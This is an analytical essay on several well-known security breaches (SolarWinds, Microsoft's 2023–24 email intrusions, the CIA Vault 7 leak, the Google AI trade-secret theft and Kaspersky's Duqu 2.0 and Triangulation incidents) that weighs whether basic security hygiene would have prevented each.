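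Practitioners were more doubtful than Wyden. Oliver Tavakoli of the security company Vectra said in SC Magazine's *Could better cyber hygiene have prevented the SolarWinds attack?* that writing and maintaining a separate policy for every server takes a substantial investment. He added that Orion servers normally make some connections to SolarWinds' support network. But a rule allowing only those connections would still have stopped the second stage of the malware. SolarWinds' chief executive had also told Wyden's office that Orion servers did not need to contact unknown machines and gained only limited functions from contacting SolarWinds itself.

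Blocking unneeded outbound traffic from every server in a large organisation is widely known but not cheap, so it meets only half of the definition of basic hygiene. Blocking it from the Orion server alone would have been cheaper, because Orion had few reasons to contact the internet and one short list of permitted addresses would have covered them. Orion also monitored much of the network and often held powerful credentials, which made its server more important to protect. An organisation can afford this control for a handful of machines, such as those that manage its network or, at an AI company, those that hold model weights. The control was therefore close to basic for the Orion server, though few customers in 2020 would have thought to lock down their monitoring server first.

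CISA's EINSTEIN system, whose cost to the government CyberScoop put at $6 billion, did worse than a default rule against unneeded connections, which does not depend on recognising the attacker. EINSTEIN inspects traffic at the edge of agencies' networks for signs of known threats, and it missed SUNBURST because no signs of that attack were known yet.

### Victims who did not use Orion

The attackers also got in by routes other than SolarWinds' software. Wales told the Senate in March 2021 that some Office 365 compromises began before the attackers delivered the Orion back door, and that CISA did not know how those compromises had started.

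For other victims, according to a CISA alert quoted by The Cyber Post, investigators found that the attackers had got in by guessing passwords, by trying common passwords against many accounts ("spraying"), and through poorly secured administrator credentials that worked over remote access services. CISA was also investigating organisations with signs of abused login tokens but no affected copy of Orion. The group could corrupt a software company's build system but was also willing to guess passwords, so MFA and decent passwords would have kept it out of some networks, at least for a while.

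### Supplier and customers compared

The attackers probably got into SolarWinds with an account they had somehow obtained, using a VPN that accepted unmanaged devices, though they may have been inside earlier. They got into most of the compromised customers through a signed update.

Several basic controls might have stopped the loss at SolarWinds, though this remains conjecture while the attackers' original way in is unknown. The company could have closed the VPN gap in the seven months between the engineer's warning and the first confirmed access. Tighter administrator rights would have made it harder to get from a mailbox to the build system, and better monitoring might have caught the attackers in the at least nine months before their test run. After the attack, SolarWinds promised to enforce MFA strictly throughout its environment and to tighten access rights for all employees, which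 suggests that it saw room for improvement in both. It also began to build its software in three separate environments with different credentials, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way. This measure addresses the attack most directly, and it goes well beyond basic hygiene.

For customers the evidence is firmer. Restricting the Orion server's outbound connections would have stopped this malware, and at some organisations it did.

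Even without a back door in Orion, the same attackers would very probably have reached many of their targets. They had entered some victims' networks without it, they were willing to spend more than a year preparing, and CISA believed they were looking for other suppliers to compromise. Chris Grove of Nozomi Networks, another security company, thought it "a bit far-fetched" to say that hygiene would have prevented an attack of this style. That is likely correct for a single high-priority agency. But without the back door the attackers would have had to break into each network separately, risking discovery each time, and it is doubtful that they could have entered so many and stayed hidden for so long.

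## Microsoft, 2023 and 2024

OPM spent $7 million a year on cybersecurity, so a shortage of money might explain some of what it neglected. Microsoft does not have that excuse, because it is one of the world's richest companies. It also sells security products and runs email for government departments. In 2023 two state-backed groups read email on its systems, and each relied on something old that Microsoft had left in place.

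The fullest account of the earlier breach is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that examined major cyber incidents. Microsoft cooperated fully with the review.

### How an old key opened government mailboxes

A Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts with forged login tokens, a method the SolarWinds attackers had used against particular organisations in 2020. Identity services sign tokens with a secret number called a signing key, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens for every account it covers. Storm-0558 had one of Microsoft's own keys, which let it forge tokens for essentially any account in Exchange Online, the company's cloud email service.

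Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should never have worked for companies and governments, which have a separate identity system with its own keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how the separation failed. In September 2018, the company began to publish details of both sets of keys in one list, for applications that served both kinds of customer. It gave developers code that checked whether a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. The mail system's developers adopted the shared list in 2022 and assumed that the code made both checks. As a result, government mailboxes accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

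The key was also past its planned retirement date of March 2021. Microsoft's enterprise system replaced keys automatically, but the consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff infrequently replaced its keys by hand. In 2021 this manual process contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert to tell staff how old the active keys were.

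Starting in May 2023, Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It could have taken far more, but the Board reported Microsoft's view that the group chose its targets selectively, weighing what it could learn against the risk of detection.

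### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day, an alert they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi" went off. It used a log of access to mailbox items to detect applications that departed from the normal pattern. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed as normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

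The State Department had the log only because it paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence. Few if any other victims had bought that licence, and Microsoft could not give them records from before the discovery. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days to recognise the forged tokens. Its early advice led the UK's NCSC to spend two days collecting victims' devices.

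The State Department's detection went well beyond basic logging. Its staff had three years' experience of unusual mailbox access, and the Board heard that few organisations studied mailbox access logs in detail. Microsoft, which was responsible for protecting the key, had not noticed anyone using it.

### The unexplained theft of the key

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable, which was that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and the crash dump, an automatic snapshot of the system's memory, had accidentally included the key. In this account, staff then moved the crash dump to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account.

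Microsoft soon realised that it had no such snapshot. It told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until 12 March 2024. In the correction, Microsoft kept a less specific version of its original explanation as its leading hypothesis, in which operational errors let the key leave the secure environment and the group then found it through the engineer's account.

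Storm-0558 compromised an engineer's account between April and August 2021. The engineer had worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, which allowed the device onto its network. This is the only other time Microsoft knows the group was in its network, so a connection to the 2023 breach is plausible, but Microsoft has no direct evidence of one. It did not have logs that could show how or when the group took the key, and the Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

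### Was the breach preventable?

The Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". The dates support this verdict better than they support House staff's claim about MFA at OPM. If Microsoft had retired the key in March 2021 as planned, it would have stopped working before the mail system began accepting consumer keys in 2022 and could not have opened a government mailbox. The argument is weaker because the theft is unexplained, and someone who could steal the 2016 key might have been able to steal its replacement. Frequent replacement would still have forced the group to keep stealing keys, with some risk of detection each time.

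Many of the controls on the Board's list go beyond basic hygiene. For example, after Chinese attackers broke into Google in 2009, the company redesigned its identity system so that, where possible, it now checks each token against a record of those it has issued. The Board's comparison with other cloud companies shows that a company of Microsoft's size can build such systems, but this is a higher standard than the one for ordinary organisations.

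Retiring old keys is closer to basic hygiene. Cyber Essentials requires organisations to remove unused accounts, and Microsoft already replaced its enterprise keys automatically. An outage justified pausing the manual process, but not leaving old keys active for two years without an alert about their age. Such an alert was probably the cheapest control that could have prevented the loss. The missing check in the mail system was a different kind of failure, a zero-day in Microsoft's own service that no customer could have patched.

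The FBI and CISA considered Storm-0558 highly sophisticated, particularly in its knowledge of identity systems, and Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to the 2009 attack. When Microsoft cancelled the key in June 2023, the group almost immediately tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. A group this persistent would probably have read some officials' email eventually, even without the key. But it would have been much less likely to get into mailboxes at 22 organisations by phishing, because it would have had to deceive people one at a time and often get past MFA as well.

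### Midnight Blizzard and the test account

On 19 January 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading its corporate email. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The same group had corrupted SolarWinds' updates, but it began its attack on Microsoft by guessing a password.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the group tried common passwords on a small number of accounts from late November 2023. It made few attempts on each account to avoid lockouts, and sent its traffic through home internet connections so that it resembled ordinary users' logins. One password worked on an account that did not have MFA. The account was in an old test tenant (a tenant is an organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud, with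 its own users and settings).

From a test account that should have led nowhere valuable, the group found an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Such an application has its own permissions and can use them without anyone being logged in. The attackers created more applications and a user account to approve them, then used the old application to give the new ones a role with access to mailboxes. Andy Robbins, who co-created a tool for mapping such permissions, interpreted Microsoft's description the same way when speaking to The Stack.

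Midnight Blizzard took emails and attachments from senior leaders and from staff in cybersecurity, legal and other teams. At first it was looking for what Microsoft knew about the group. Microsoft itself detected the intrusion on 12 January, about seven weeks after it began, by reviewing logs of mailbox activity.

Some of the stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets, including ones that customers had shared with Microsoft. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the emails to access some source code repositories and internal systems. The company had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

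This breach was a clearer failure of basic hygiene than the theft of US officials' email. The attackers got in because an account had a guessable password and no multi-factor authentication (MFA), which Cyber Essentials requires for all cloud services. MFA would very probably have stopped this attempt. Removing the test application, or its permissions, would have kept the attackers out of executives' mailboxes even after they guessed the password.

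It is harder to judge whether the group would have succeeded another way. Its later entry into the source code is weak evidence, because the group used secrets from the first theft. Microsoft also reported that some parts of the attack, such as password spraying, grew as much as tenfold in February 2024, which shows determination but doesn't establish that the attempts worked. Stronger evidence comes from the group's record of spending more than a year preparing the SolarWinds attack. It would probably have found a way into some part of Microsoft, but without the weak test account it would have needed a harder method.

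### Missing controls and incomplete inventories

An organisation can lack a control altogether, or it can have the control but fail to apply it to systems it has lost track of. OPM's problem with MFA was mostly a missing control. Microsoft had a mandatory MFA policy but had not applied it to the old test tenant. The company said that the same tenant, if set up in 2024, would have been required to have MFA turned on.

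The 2016 key fits this description less neatly, because Microsoft once knew about it and had planned to retire it, but postponed the work and then lost track of it. The key still gave access to something valuable after it had stopped serving its original purpose, as did TalkTalk's inherited web pages and Optus's dormant domain.

The distinction matters because a company can fix a missing control by buying or enforcing it, but to fix an incomplete inventory it has to search for things that nobody is looking after and find out what each one connects to. A larger company has more to search, so money helps less than one might expect. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) states that the most consequential failures rarely come from one missing control, and more often come from several gaps and unmanaged assets that attackers can link together.

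### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft launched a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. After finding Midnight Blizzard, it promised to apply current standards to its old systems even where that disrupted its business. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the programme by April 2025. Although many of the individual fixes are inexpensive, applying them across a company this large is evidently expensive.

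SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that Microsoft had moved all its consumer and enterprise token-signing keys into specially protected hardware or isolated virtual machines, and now replaced them automatically. Microsoft said that by November 2025 it used standard code to check more than 94% of its enterprise identity system's tokens within the company, which reduces the chance that a team will again omit a check.

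Microsoft's clean-up figures show how much had accumulated. The early figures come from TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* and CIO Dive, and the later ones from Microsoft's own progress reports.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 (September 2024) | 1.4 million (July 2026) |
| Unused or old tenants removed | 5.75 million (September 2024) | 6.3 million (April 2025), then a further 560,000 (November 2025) |
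| MFA that resists phishing | 92% of employee accounts (April 2025) | 99.97% of user and device pairs (July 2026) |
| Credentials isolated so that they cannot be used across security boundaries | About 94% (April 2025) | 98.7% (July 2026) |

Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board while he was the NSA's director of cybersecurity, also wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to clear out old technology (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). But the percentages can cover only the accounts and credentials that Microsoft knows about, and before 2024 a forgotten test tenant might well have been missing from a figure like the one for MFA. The number of tenants removed may be better evidence of progress, because an old account could have survived in any of them.

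The programme is also unfinished. It had 28 objectives in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. Applications' excessive permissions let Midnight Blizzard get from a test account to executives' email, and Microsoft has been slower to reduce them than to introduce MFA. It put the reduction work at 78% complete in November 2025, when MFA already covered 99.6% of users and devices.

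## Insiders at the CIA and Google

Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the CIA, and Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had access, unlike the attackers at OPM, SolarWinds and Microsoft. Their employers had given them accounts and trusted them with secret material, which both men copied in bulk. The CIA had few of the controls that might have stopped Schulte. Google had many of those controls but still took 19 months to discover Ding's main theft.

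### The CIA's hacking tools

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, known as Vault 7. The CIA learned of the theft from this announcement, about a year after it happened. The agency's internal inquiry became public because Senator Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department after it was used as evidence in court, according to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

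The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft of the agency's hacking tools the largest data loss in its history. The tools were on DevLAN, the network where the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed its software. The report described the centre's daily security practices as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator-level passwords, most of the sensitive tools were not separated from one another, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. There were no effective controls on copying files to USB sticks or external drives. DevLAN also lacked user activity monitoring and robust server auditing.

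Some of these gaps made others worse. When several people use one administrator password, even a good log may not show which of them copied something. The task force also lacked the records to determine how much the thief took, and its estimate ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes.

Evidence at Schulte's trial closely matched the findings. According to Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, the government showed that Schulte had put outside CDs and thumb drives into his CIA workstation, copied a months-old backup file and set an administrator password for the files. He also tried to make sure that one terabyte of data transferred properly, which suggests the loss was nearer the bottom of the range.

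The CIA task force acknowledged that DevLAN nevertheless met every agency requirement at the time, and the agency had certified and accredited it. OPM's inspector general had complained that 11 systems lacked this kind of approval. DevLAN had it but was still badly protected, because the requirements behind the approval were inadequate.

The CIA knew what safeguards DevLAN lacked, because it had put better ones on its main office network. It had also had a warning from another agency's breach. IOL noted that the theft came nearly three years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took classified files about the NSA's surveillance. But the CIA let the units that ran "mission systems" such as DevLAN decide how, or whether, to police themselves, and those units wanted speed. Unlike the weak test tenant that Microsoft had overlooked, DevLAN was in daily use by the people who built the CIA's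 most sensitive tools.

The task force wrote that the CIA "might still be unaware of the loss" if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of having them published. It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

DevLAN's Gold folder, which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code, had better protection and was probably not stolen. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because WikiLeaks had published older material when Gold contained newer versions that were easier to exploit. The case resembles the comparison between SolarWinds customers with and without a strict firewall, but it is weaker evidence that the protection worked, because the thief may have found Gold, at several terabytes, too big to copy.

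A jury convicted Schulte of the leak in July 2022, after earlier proceedings ended inconclusively, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former CIA agent accused of sending classified information to WikiLeaks*. NBC Miami reported that his trials in 2022 and 2023 also led to a conviction for possessing images of child sexual abuse. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these crimes, along with computer hacking and lying to the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

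People disagree about how much harm the leak did. A former CIA deputy director called it a "digital Pearl Harbor" at the trial, but Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) judged the leak largely inconsequential because most of the documents were manuals for old tools.

### Google's AI data centres

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its data centres for training AI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Some files described Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs, and the systems it builds around graphics processing units (GPUs), the AI chips it buys from another company. Others covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work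 together as a supercomputer. The seven categories of trade secret in the indictment do not include model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training.

The indictment cited more than 1,000 files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The trial concerned 105 documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets.

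Google's defences were much better than DevLAN's. All employees needed a second factor to log in, and Google identified every device before allowing it onto the corporate network. Google logged employees' file transfers, including those to outside storage services, and ran a data loss prevention system, which watches for sensitive data leaving a network. It also automatically limited network access for staff who travelled to China. Prosecutors had a reason to present these defences favourably, because information legally counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. But the controls they listed are specific, and the logs certainly existed, since Google later used them to reconstruct the theft.

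Ding got past the monitoring by copying the contents of internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those. The indictment states that this helped him evade immediate detection but does not explain why. A plausible reason is that the PDFs lacked whatever labels or features identified the originals as confidential.

Google noticed only when Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave the company. He signed a declaration that he had deleted every copy, and did not mention the earlier uploads. The same day, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his office in the United States to make it look as if he were there. By then Ding had founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan,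 and pitched it to investors in Beijing.

He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned about the pitch, cut off his access and searched his network activity logs, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The first of these was 19 months old by then, and the last was almost eight months old.

Google could have found the other files sooner. On 8 December it already knew that Ding had sent confidential files to a personal account, and the search that exposed the rest three weeks later used data it already held. The delay mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had already signed the declaration by then. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on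 a one-way ticket.

### What the court could establish about Ding's intent

Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026 after deliberating for three hours. Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven were for economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department said this was the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

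On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence about Ding's intent but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

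Judge Chhabria's main difficulty was timing. Ding had finished the uploads at issue by the spring of 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came mostly from that autumn. At a hearing that Courthouse News covered, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did in September or October. His later ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

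An 11-day trial, with Ding's emails and investor presentations in evidence, did not establish whom he meant to benefit when he copied the files. Google's security staff had far less evidence in 2022. Ding uploaded the first files more than three weeks before the earliest emails prosecutors cited about a job at a Chinese start-up, so even someone reading his correspondence might have seen nothing wrong at first.

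Chhabria was applying the criminal standard of proof to one particular motive, but Google did not need to know Ding's intentions to stop the loss. It only had to notice that he was sending hundreds of confidential files to a personal account and make him stop.

### How far the basics reach

Much of basic hygiene is irrelevant when the thief works for the victim. Prompt updates and firewalls against inbound connections are meant to keep outsiders out. MFA might have kept X2 out of OPM, but it did not stop Ding, because he had his own second factor. The controls that still matter are limits on access, logs and restrictions on where data can go.

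At the CIA, giving each administrator a separate account would have been a cheap way to make actions traceable. Blocking removable media on machines that held hacking tools is also an old and fairly inexpensive measure, although Cyber Essentials covers such media only in its rule on auto-run. The CIA task force was more cautious about monitoring and auditing, which it thought "could have deterred, detected, and possibly prevented the theft". That caution is sensible because an administrator may be able to switch off logging or alter the logs, so logs are most useful when somebody else controls them.

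It is less clear that Google gave too many people access. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents and that some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). According to the indictment, however, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. The jury accepted that Google's measures were legally reasonable when it convicted Ding of theft, but a company can meet that standard and still give too many people access.

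Tighter limits on access would have reduced the loss only if they had kept Ding from files that he took. His job entitled him to a good deal of information about the data centres, so he could have taken some of the files under almost any rule. But he worked mainly on software, including software for GPUs, and it is doubtful that he needed the internal specifications of the TPU. Compartmentalisation, which gives people access only to the parts of a project they work on, might have kept those from him.

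Other failures were in how the CIA monitored its staff, not in computer settings. Its medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence staff did not always share what they knew, so nobody put together the warning signs about employees who might be a risk. The CIA's regular security reviews of people with special privileges concentrated on the main office network and left out the developers of its hacking tools. Schulte had shown warning signs. The US Attorney whose office prosecuted him said that he wanted revenge for the CIA's response to his earlier security breaches, NBC Miami reported.

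Deciding when to act on such signs is hard. Many employees resent their managers, and some copy their own work to keep a record of it, as Ding claimed to have done, but very few are thieves. A company that treated each of them as a suspect would make many false accusations and probably turn some employees against it. Ding's explanation was false but ordinary, and Google's investigator believed it, or at least did not disprove it.

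The term "hygiene failure" therefore fits only part of the insider problem. It fits DevLAN, where shared passwords and missing logs would have been faults even if every employee had been loyal. Google, however, had the standard controls, and its clearest mistake was an investigation that stopped too early. Calling that a hygiene failure would stretch the term to cover any precaution that looks obvious afterwards.

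### Whether the thefts would have happened anyway

Both men's employers had given them access. At the CIA, blocking removable media is the basic control most likely to have stopped the loss, supported by individual administrator accounts and monitoring. No basic control stands out as clearly for Google. Blocking uploads to personal cloud accounts would have closed the route Ding used, but that is a form of outbound filtering, and it is awkward at a company that sells cloud storage.

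Both men could still have taken some material without the routes they chose. Someone who can read a document can photograph the screen or memorise the important parts, and controls on USB drives or uploads do not prevent that. But these methods are slow. Photographing 14,000 pages would have taken Ding many hours and given colleagues more chances to notice, and photographs would have been a poor way to take a terabyte of data from DevLAN. Basic controls probably could not have stopped a determined insider from taking something, but they could have made the loss much smaller.

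Insiders also get fewer attempts than a group like Midnight Blizzard. A foreign intelligence service that fails with one password can try another the next day, but an employee caught copying files usually loses the job and the access that came with it. Early detection therefore helps more against a lone insider than against a state, unless the state can recruit a second employee. Google caught Ding's last uploads within a week, but by then he had already had the main collection for seven months.

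## Kaspersky, 2015 and 2023: attacks built on unknown flaws

OPM, Microsoft and the CIA had each left at least one fairly cheap precaution undone. Kaspersky, the Moscow security company that exposed the Equation group, is the hardest case for the view that such lapses usually decide these cases and that an organisation that avoids them should be reasonably safe. Kaspersky finds intruders for a living, and it reported that the first computers attacked had every available update, but spies still got into its network in 2014 and later into dozens of its managers' iPhones.

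### Duqu 2.0

In early spring 2015 Kaspersky tested a prototype product for detecting advanced attackers on its own network and found intruders there. According to Kaspersky's *Duqu is back* (2015), the intruders wanted details of its newest technologies and of its investigations into other spying groups. They ignored departments such as sales and marketing. They stole intellectual property, though Kaspersky said nothing they saw was critical to how its products work.

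Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015) traces the attack on the company to an employee in one of its smaller Asia-Pacific offices. Investigators suspected spear phishing, because the attackers had wiped the mailbox and browsing history on one of the first infected machines. Since the machines were fully up to date, Kaspersky concluded that the attackers got in with a zero-day. They apparently used another to turn an ordinary user's account into a domain administrator's, and a third to run code in the kernel, the core of Windows.

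The evidence for these three zero-days is uneven. Kaspersky recovered the code that exploited the kernel flaw, which Microsoft fixed on 9 June 2015, a day before Kaspersky announced the breach. For the administrator flaw, which Microsoft had fixed in November 2014, Kaspersky had only log entries that matched Microsoft's description of such an attack. The state of the machines led it to infer that the attackers had used a zero-day to get in. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because even a fully updated computer will run a harmful program if its user opens one.

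Duqu 2.0 ran almost entirely in memory. Most malware leaves a file on the disk that antivirus software can find, but Duqu 2.0 left none on most machines and disappeared when the computer restarted. The attackers could accept losing it this way because they controlled the server that manages the network, which regularly sent the malware out again. They also installed small programs on a few computers with direct internet connections, so that they could log back in with stolen credentials if a power cut cleared every machine at once.

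The malware disguised its activity as that of Kaspersky's own antivirus, so the antivirus did not flag it. This was a better disguise than the fake McAfee software X2 used at OPM. The Duqu group also changed its encryption and file names for each victim, so that discovering one infection would not expose the others. It had better operational security than the Equation group, which reused its own code.

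Kaspersky's competitor Symantec agreed in *Duqu 2.0* that the malware stayed in memory and was written by the same people as Duqu, a 2011 spying tool with many similarities to Stuxnet. Symantec found further victims, including telecoms operators in Europe and North Africa. Kaspersky estimated fewer than 100 victims in all, some of them connected with the international talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

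### Operation Triangulation

In early 2023, Kaspersky noticed odd traffic from iPhones on its office Wi-Fi network for mobile devices. The phones contacted Apple's message service and downloaded what could have been a small attachment. They then exchanged data with unfamiliar servers until they restarted.

Encryption hid the content of this traffic, and the available forensic tools did not work on the phones, so the investigators studied backup copies instead. Kaspersky later described how they matched the backups against the times of the suspicious connections and found traces of a system program that should no longer have been running. Because the investigators assumed that the attackers could read their messages and listen through their phones' microphones, they met in person, with the phones in flight mode and sometimes in bags that block radio signals. They needed several months to collect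 every stage of the attack.

The attack began with an iMessage that the phone processed without displaying it, sounding an alert or needing the owner to tap anything. A chain of four zero-days then gave the attackers full control of the phone. Their code deleted the message, checked that the phone belonged to an intended target and installed spyware. Kaspersky's *A matter of triangulation* (2023) reports that the spyware sent out microphone recordings, photos from messaging apps and the phone's location, and that several dozen phones belonging to senior employees were infected. Kaspersky's *Connecting the dots* adds that researchers were among the victims.

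The oldest traces dated from 2019, and Kaspersky (2023) reported that the attack was still going on in June 2023. The spyware did not survive a restart, and the attackers had to send it again each time, so these dates do not mean that they listened to every phone for four years.

One of the zero-days relied on a hardware feature of Apple's chips that Apple's own software does not use. Kaspersky researchers Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) could not work out how the attackers had learned of this feature. They called the attack chain the most sophisticated they had ever seen.

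### How far to trust the victim's account

Kaspersky has even more reason than most victims to stress its attackers' skill, because a security company that falls for an ordinary trick will lose customers. It described the thinking behind Duqu 2.0 as "a generation ahead of anything seen in the APT world", and it credited one of its own products with detecting each attack. Its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, blamed the iPhone attack mainly on Apple's closed operating system.

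Other companies' evidence supports the main technical claims. Symantec examined Duqu 2.0 independently. Apple fixed an iPhone kernel flaw that Kaspersky had reported, and Sophos' *Apple patch fixes zero-day kernel hole reported by Kaspersky* noted that the malware apparently did not depend on user error. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists two of the Triangulation flaws as former zero-days.

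The claim that Kaspersky had the basics in place has less support. Kaspersky itself reported that the first infected computers were up to date, and it published far more about the malware than about its access rights or the separation between its offices. The iPhone attack is the better counterexample because it did not depend on anything an employee did.

### What updates, MFA and training could have done

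No update could have fixed these flaws before the software vendors knew about them. Costin Raiu, who directed Kaspersky's research team, was asked whether the company used EMET, a Microsoft tool that makes unknown flaws harder to exploit. He replied in the comments on Kaspersky's *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0* that EMET could not stop the kernel attack either.

Newer software might still have given iPhone owners some protection. The attack that Larin and colleagues reconstructed was built for versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, up to 16.2. Apple did not fix the two flaws on Google's list until versions 16.5.1 and 16.6. Phones running versions in between were still vulnerable, but the attackers would probably have had to adapt their code. The attackers also blocked updates on phones they had already infected.

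MFA would have done little in either case. On Kaspersky's network, the attackers exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights and reused credentials from computers they already controlled, so they could largely avoid the logins where MFA applies. On the iPhones, the spyware ran on devices their owners had already unlocked. At most, MFA would have made any stolen passwords less useful elsewhere.

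Training might have helped the employee in the Asia-Pacific office if the 2015 attack started with a phishing message, though the attackers could then have written to somebody else. Training could not have helped the victims of the 2023 attack, because they never saw the iMessage attachment. Boris Larin, one of the three researchers, still advised people in Kaspersky's press release to be careful with iMessage attachments from unfamiliar sources.

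Prompt updates became a useful defense later. In 2025 Google found the two Triangulation flaws in Coruna, a kit that attacks iPhones through websites. A customer of a surveillance company used it first. A suspected Russian espionage group then used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and later criminals put it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this points to a market in "second hand" zero-days. Coruna does not work on the latest version of iOS, so the criminals' victims could have protected themselves with a free update, an option Kaspersky's managers did not have in 2022.

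### Detection, and what else helped

Detection is the main defence against unknown flaws, because intruders still have to explore the network and send data out, which can look unusual even when nobody knows about the flaw. Unlike EINSTEIN, which missed SUNBURST, Kaspersky's monitoring did not depend on recognising a known threat. It caught Triangulation because iPhones were contacting servers they had no obvious reason to contact. The separate Wi-Fi network for mobile devices probably helped, since there was less other traffic to hide in.

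Logging is a basic control, so basic hygiene contributed to this success. But somebody also had to notice the pattern and pursue it for months, and few organisations employ malware researchers. Detection came late, perhaps four years after the first iPhone infections.

Kaspersky might have found Duqu 2.0 sooner. In November 2014, Microsoft published guidance on recognising attacks that used the administrator flaw, and Kaspersky's logs contained matching entries. If the attackers used the flaw before Microsoft fixed it, as Kaspersky believes, searching old logs that month could have exposed them well before the prototype did. Searching old logs whenever a vendor announces that attackers are exploiting a flaw takes far less work than inventing a new detection product.

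An organisation can also expose fewer devices. Leaving phones outside meeting rooms prevents them from recording the meetings, and Kaspersky's investigators adopted much the same rule once they knew about the spyware. Keeping sensitive work off phones altogether would protect more but be much less convenient. On the office network, a barrier between small branches and the research systems might have slowed the Duqu group, though domain administrator rights would have helped it get past many such barriers.

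Hardened phone settings are a cheaper defense. In 2022 Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off features spyware has often attacked. Kaspersky thought it would most probably help against Triangulation. Coruna stops running if the setting is on, although Google does not explain why Coruna's developers designed it that way. According to SC Media's *Apple*, researchers have also documented attacks with the commercial spyware Pegasus and Predator that Lockdown Mode blocked.

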